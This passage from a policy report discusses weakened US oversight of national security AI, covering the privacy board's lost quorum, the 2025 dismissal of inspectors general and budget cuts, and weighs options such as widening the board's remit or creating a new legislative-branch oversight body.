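The staff had also published a report on how the FBI ranks domestic terrorism threats. They credited the FBI with considerable effort, but concluded that the process lacked rigour and clarity and had little effect on where resources went. The report is good evidence that the remaining staff can still criticise the FBI, although telling an agency that it sets priorities badly is easier than telling it to give up a power it wants.

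The lack of a quorum may affect future work more than the reports so far. A full board had approved both the FBI study and the Section 702 study. If a new study of AI in counterterrorism needs the same approval, the board cannot give it without a quorum. The board is also waiting for a quorum to reconsider its own use of AI. In PCLOB's *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it said that it used no AI covered by the federal rules.

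### The removal of inspectors general

On 24 January 2025, three days after the emails to the privacy board, the White House dismissed about 17 inspectors general, also by email. The law required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. Eight of the inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate anyone, because the president could dismiss them again after giving Congress his reasons and waiting 30 days.

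The effect of the removals on AI audits is not obvious. The eight inspectors general who sued included those for veterans affairs, agriculture and small business. All three offices still published critical findings about AI in 2026, on clinical chatbots, missing security approvals and an unlisted fraud pilot. Career auditors, who kept their jobs, do much of this work.

But published reports can't show which audits a cautious leader chose not to start, or which criticisms someone softened in a draft. Long vacancies increase the risk of such caution, since an acting inspector general who hopes for the permanent job has a reason not to annoy the president. Some posts still had no permanent successor almost two years later. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *119th Congress* lists a nominee for the Education Department who was awaiting a Senate vote in early December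 2026, and one for the Interior Department who had a committee hearing in November.

Budget cuts also put pressure on reviewers, though more slowly. The Department of Justice budget request for 2027 would cut its inspector general's office from 560 posts to 544 and the office's funding from $149 million to about $146 million. The cut is small and has no stated connection with AI. But the office's review independently supported the privacy board's findings on FBI searches, and few others could have done so.

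### Who should oversee national security AI?

In 2024, before the removals, Just Security proposed that Congress either widen the privacy board's mandate or create a new body to oversee AI in national security. The board's counterterrorism mandate already covers many of these tools, but it could miss others, such as those used to look for foreign spies. Just Security also raised the concern that the board's public reports had not examined how surveillance affects racial groups and minority communities.

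Widening the board's remit would be quicker. The board already has a legal right to classified material, staff with clearances and years of experience negotiating with intelligence agencies. But all its members except the chair work part-time, and only one had ever served a full six years. Asking the same few people to cover every national security AI tool would make each review slower or shallower.

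If Congress created a new body, it could require full-time members, some of them experts in machine learning, and give the body an explicit right to training data, test results and models. It could also give the body a mandate to follow a tool from the decision to use it through every later change. But setting it up would take time. CTIVD was already an established committee and still needed 15 months to prepare for its new powers. A new American body would also have to find secure offices and wait for its staff's clearances, while agencies kept introducing tools.

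Under either plan, the body could only recommend that an agency stop using a system, and the president could probably dismiss its members. Congress could write a clear limit on removal into the law, which the appeals judges found missing from the privacy board's statute. Such a limit might not survive the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling, even for a body that only gives advice.

It might be safer to place the new body in the legislative branch, like GAO, where the president can't fire its head. The intelligence agencies would probably resist, since they already restrict GAO's access to their core work, and Congress would have to pass a law to override that restriction. Bloch-Wehba (2026), in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3*, argues for independent oversight under the Privacy Act of 1974, which governs federal agencies' records about people. That could help with AI tools that rely on personal data,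 but many national security tools analyse other things, such as malicious software.

Congress could also let an oversight body's staff begin new reviews when the body has no quorum. This would have allowed the privacy board to start a study of AI in 2025. But a president might then find it easier to leave the seats empty, because reports would keep appearing under the board's name.
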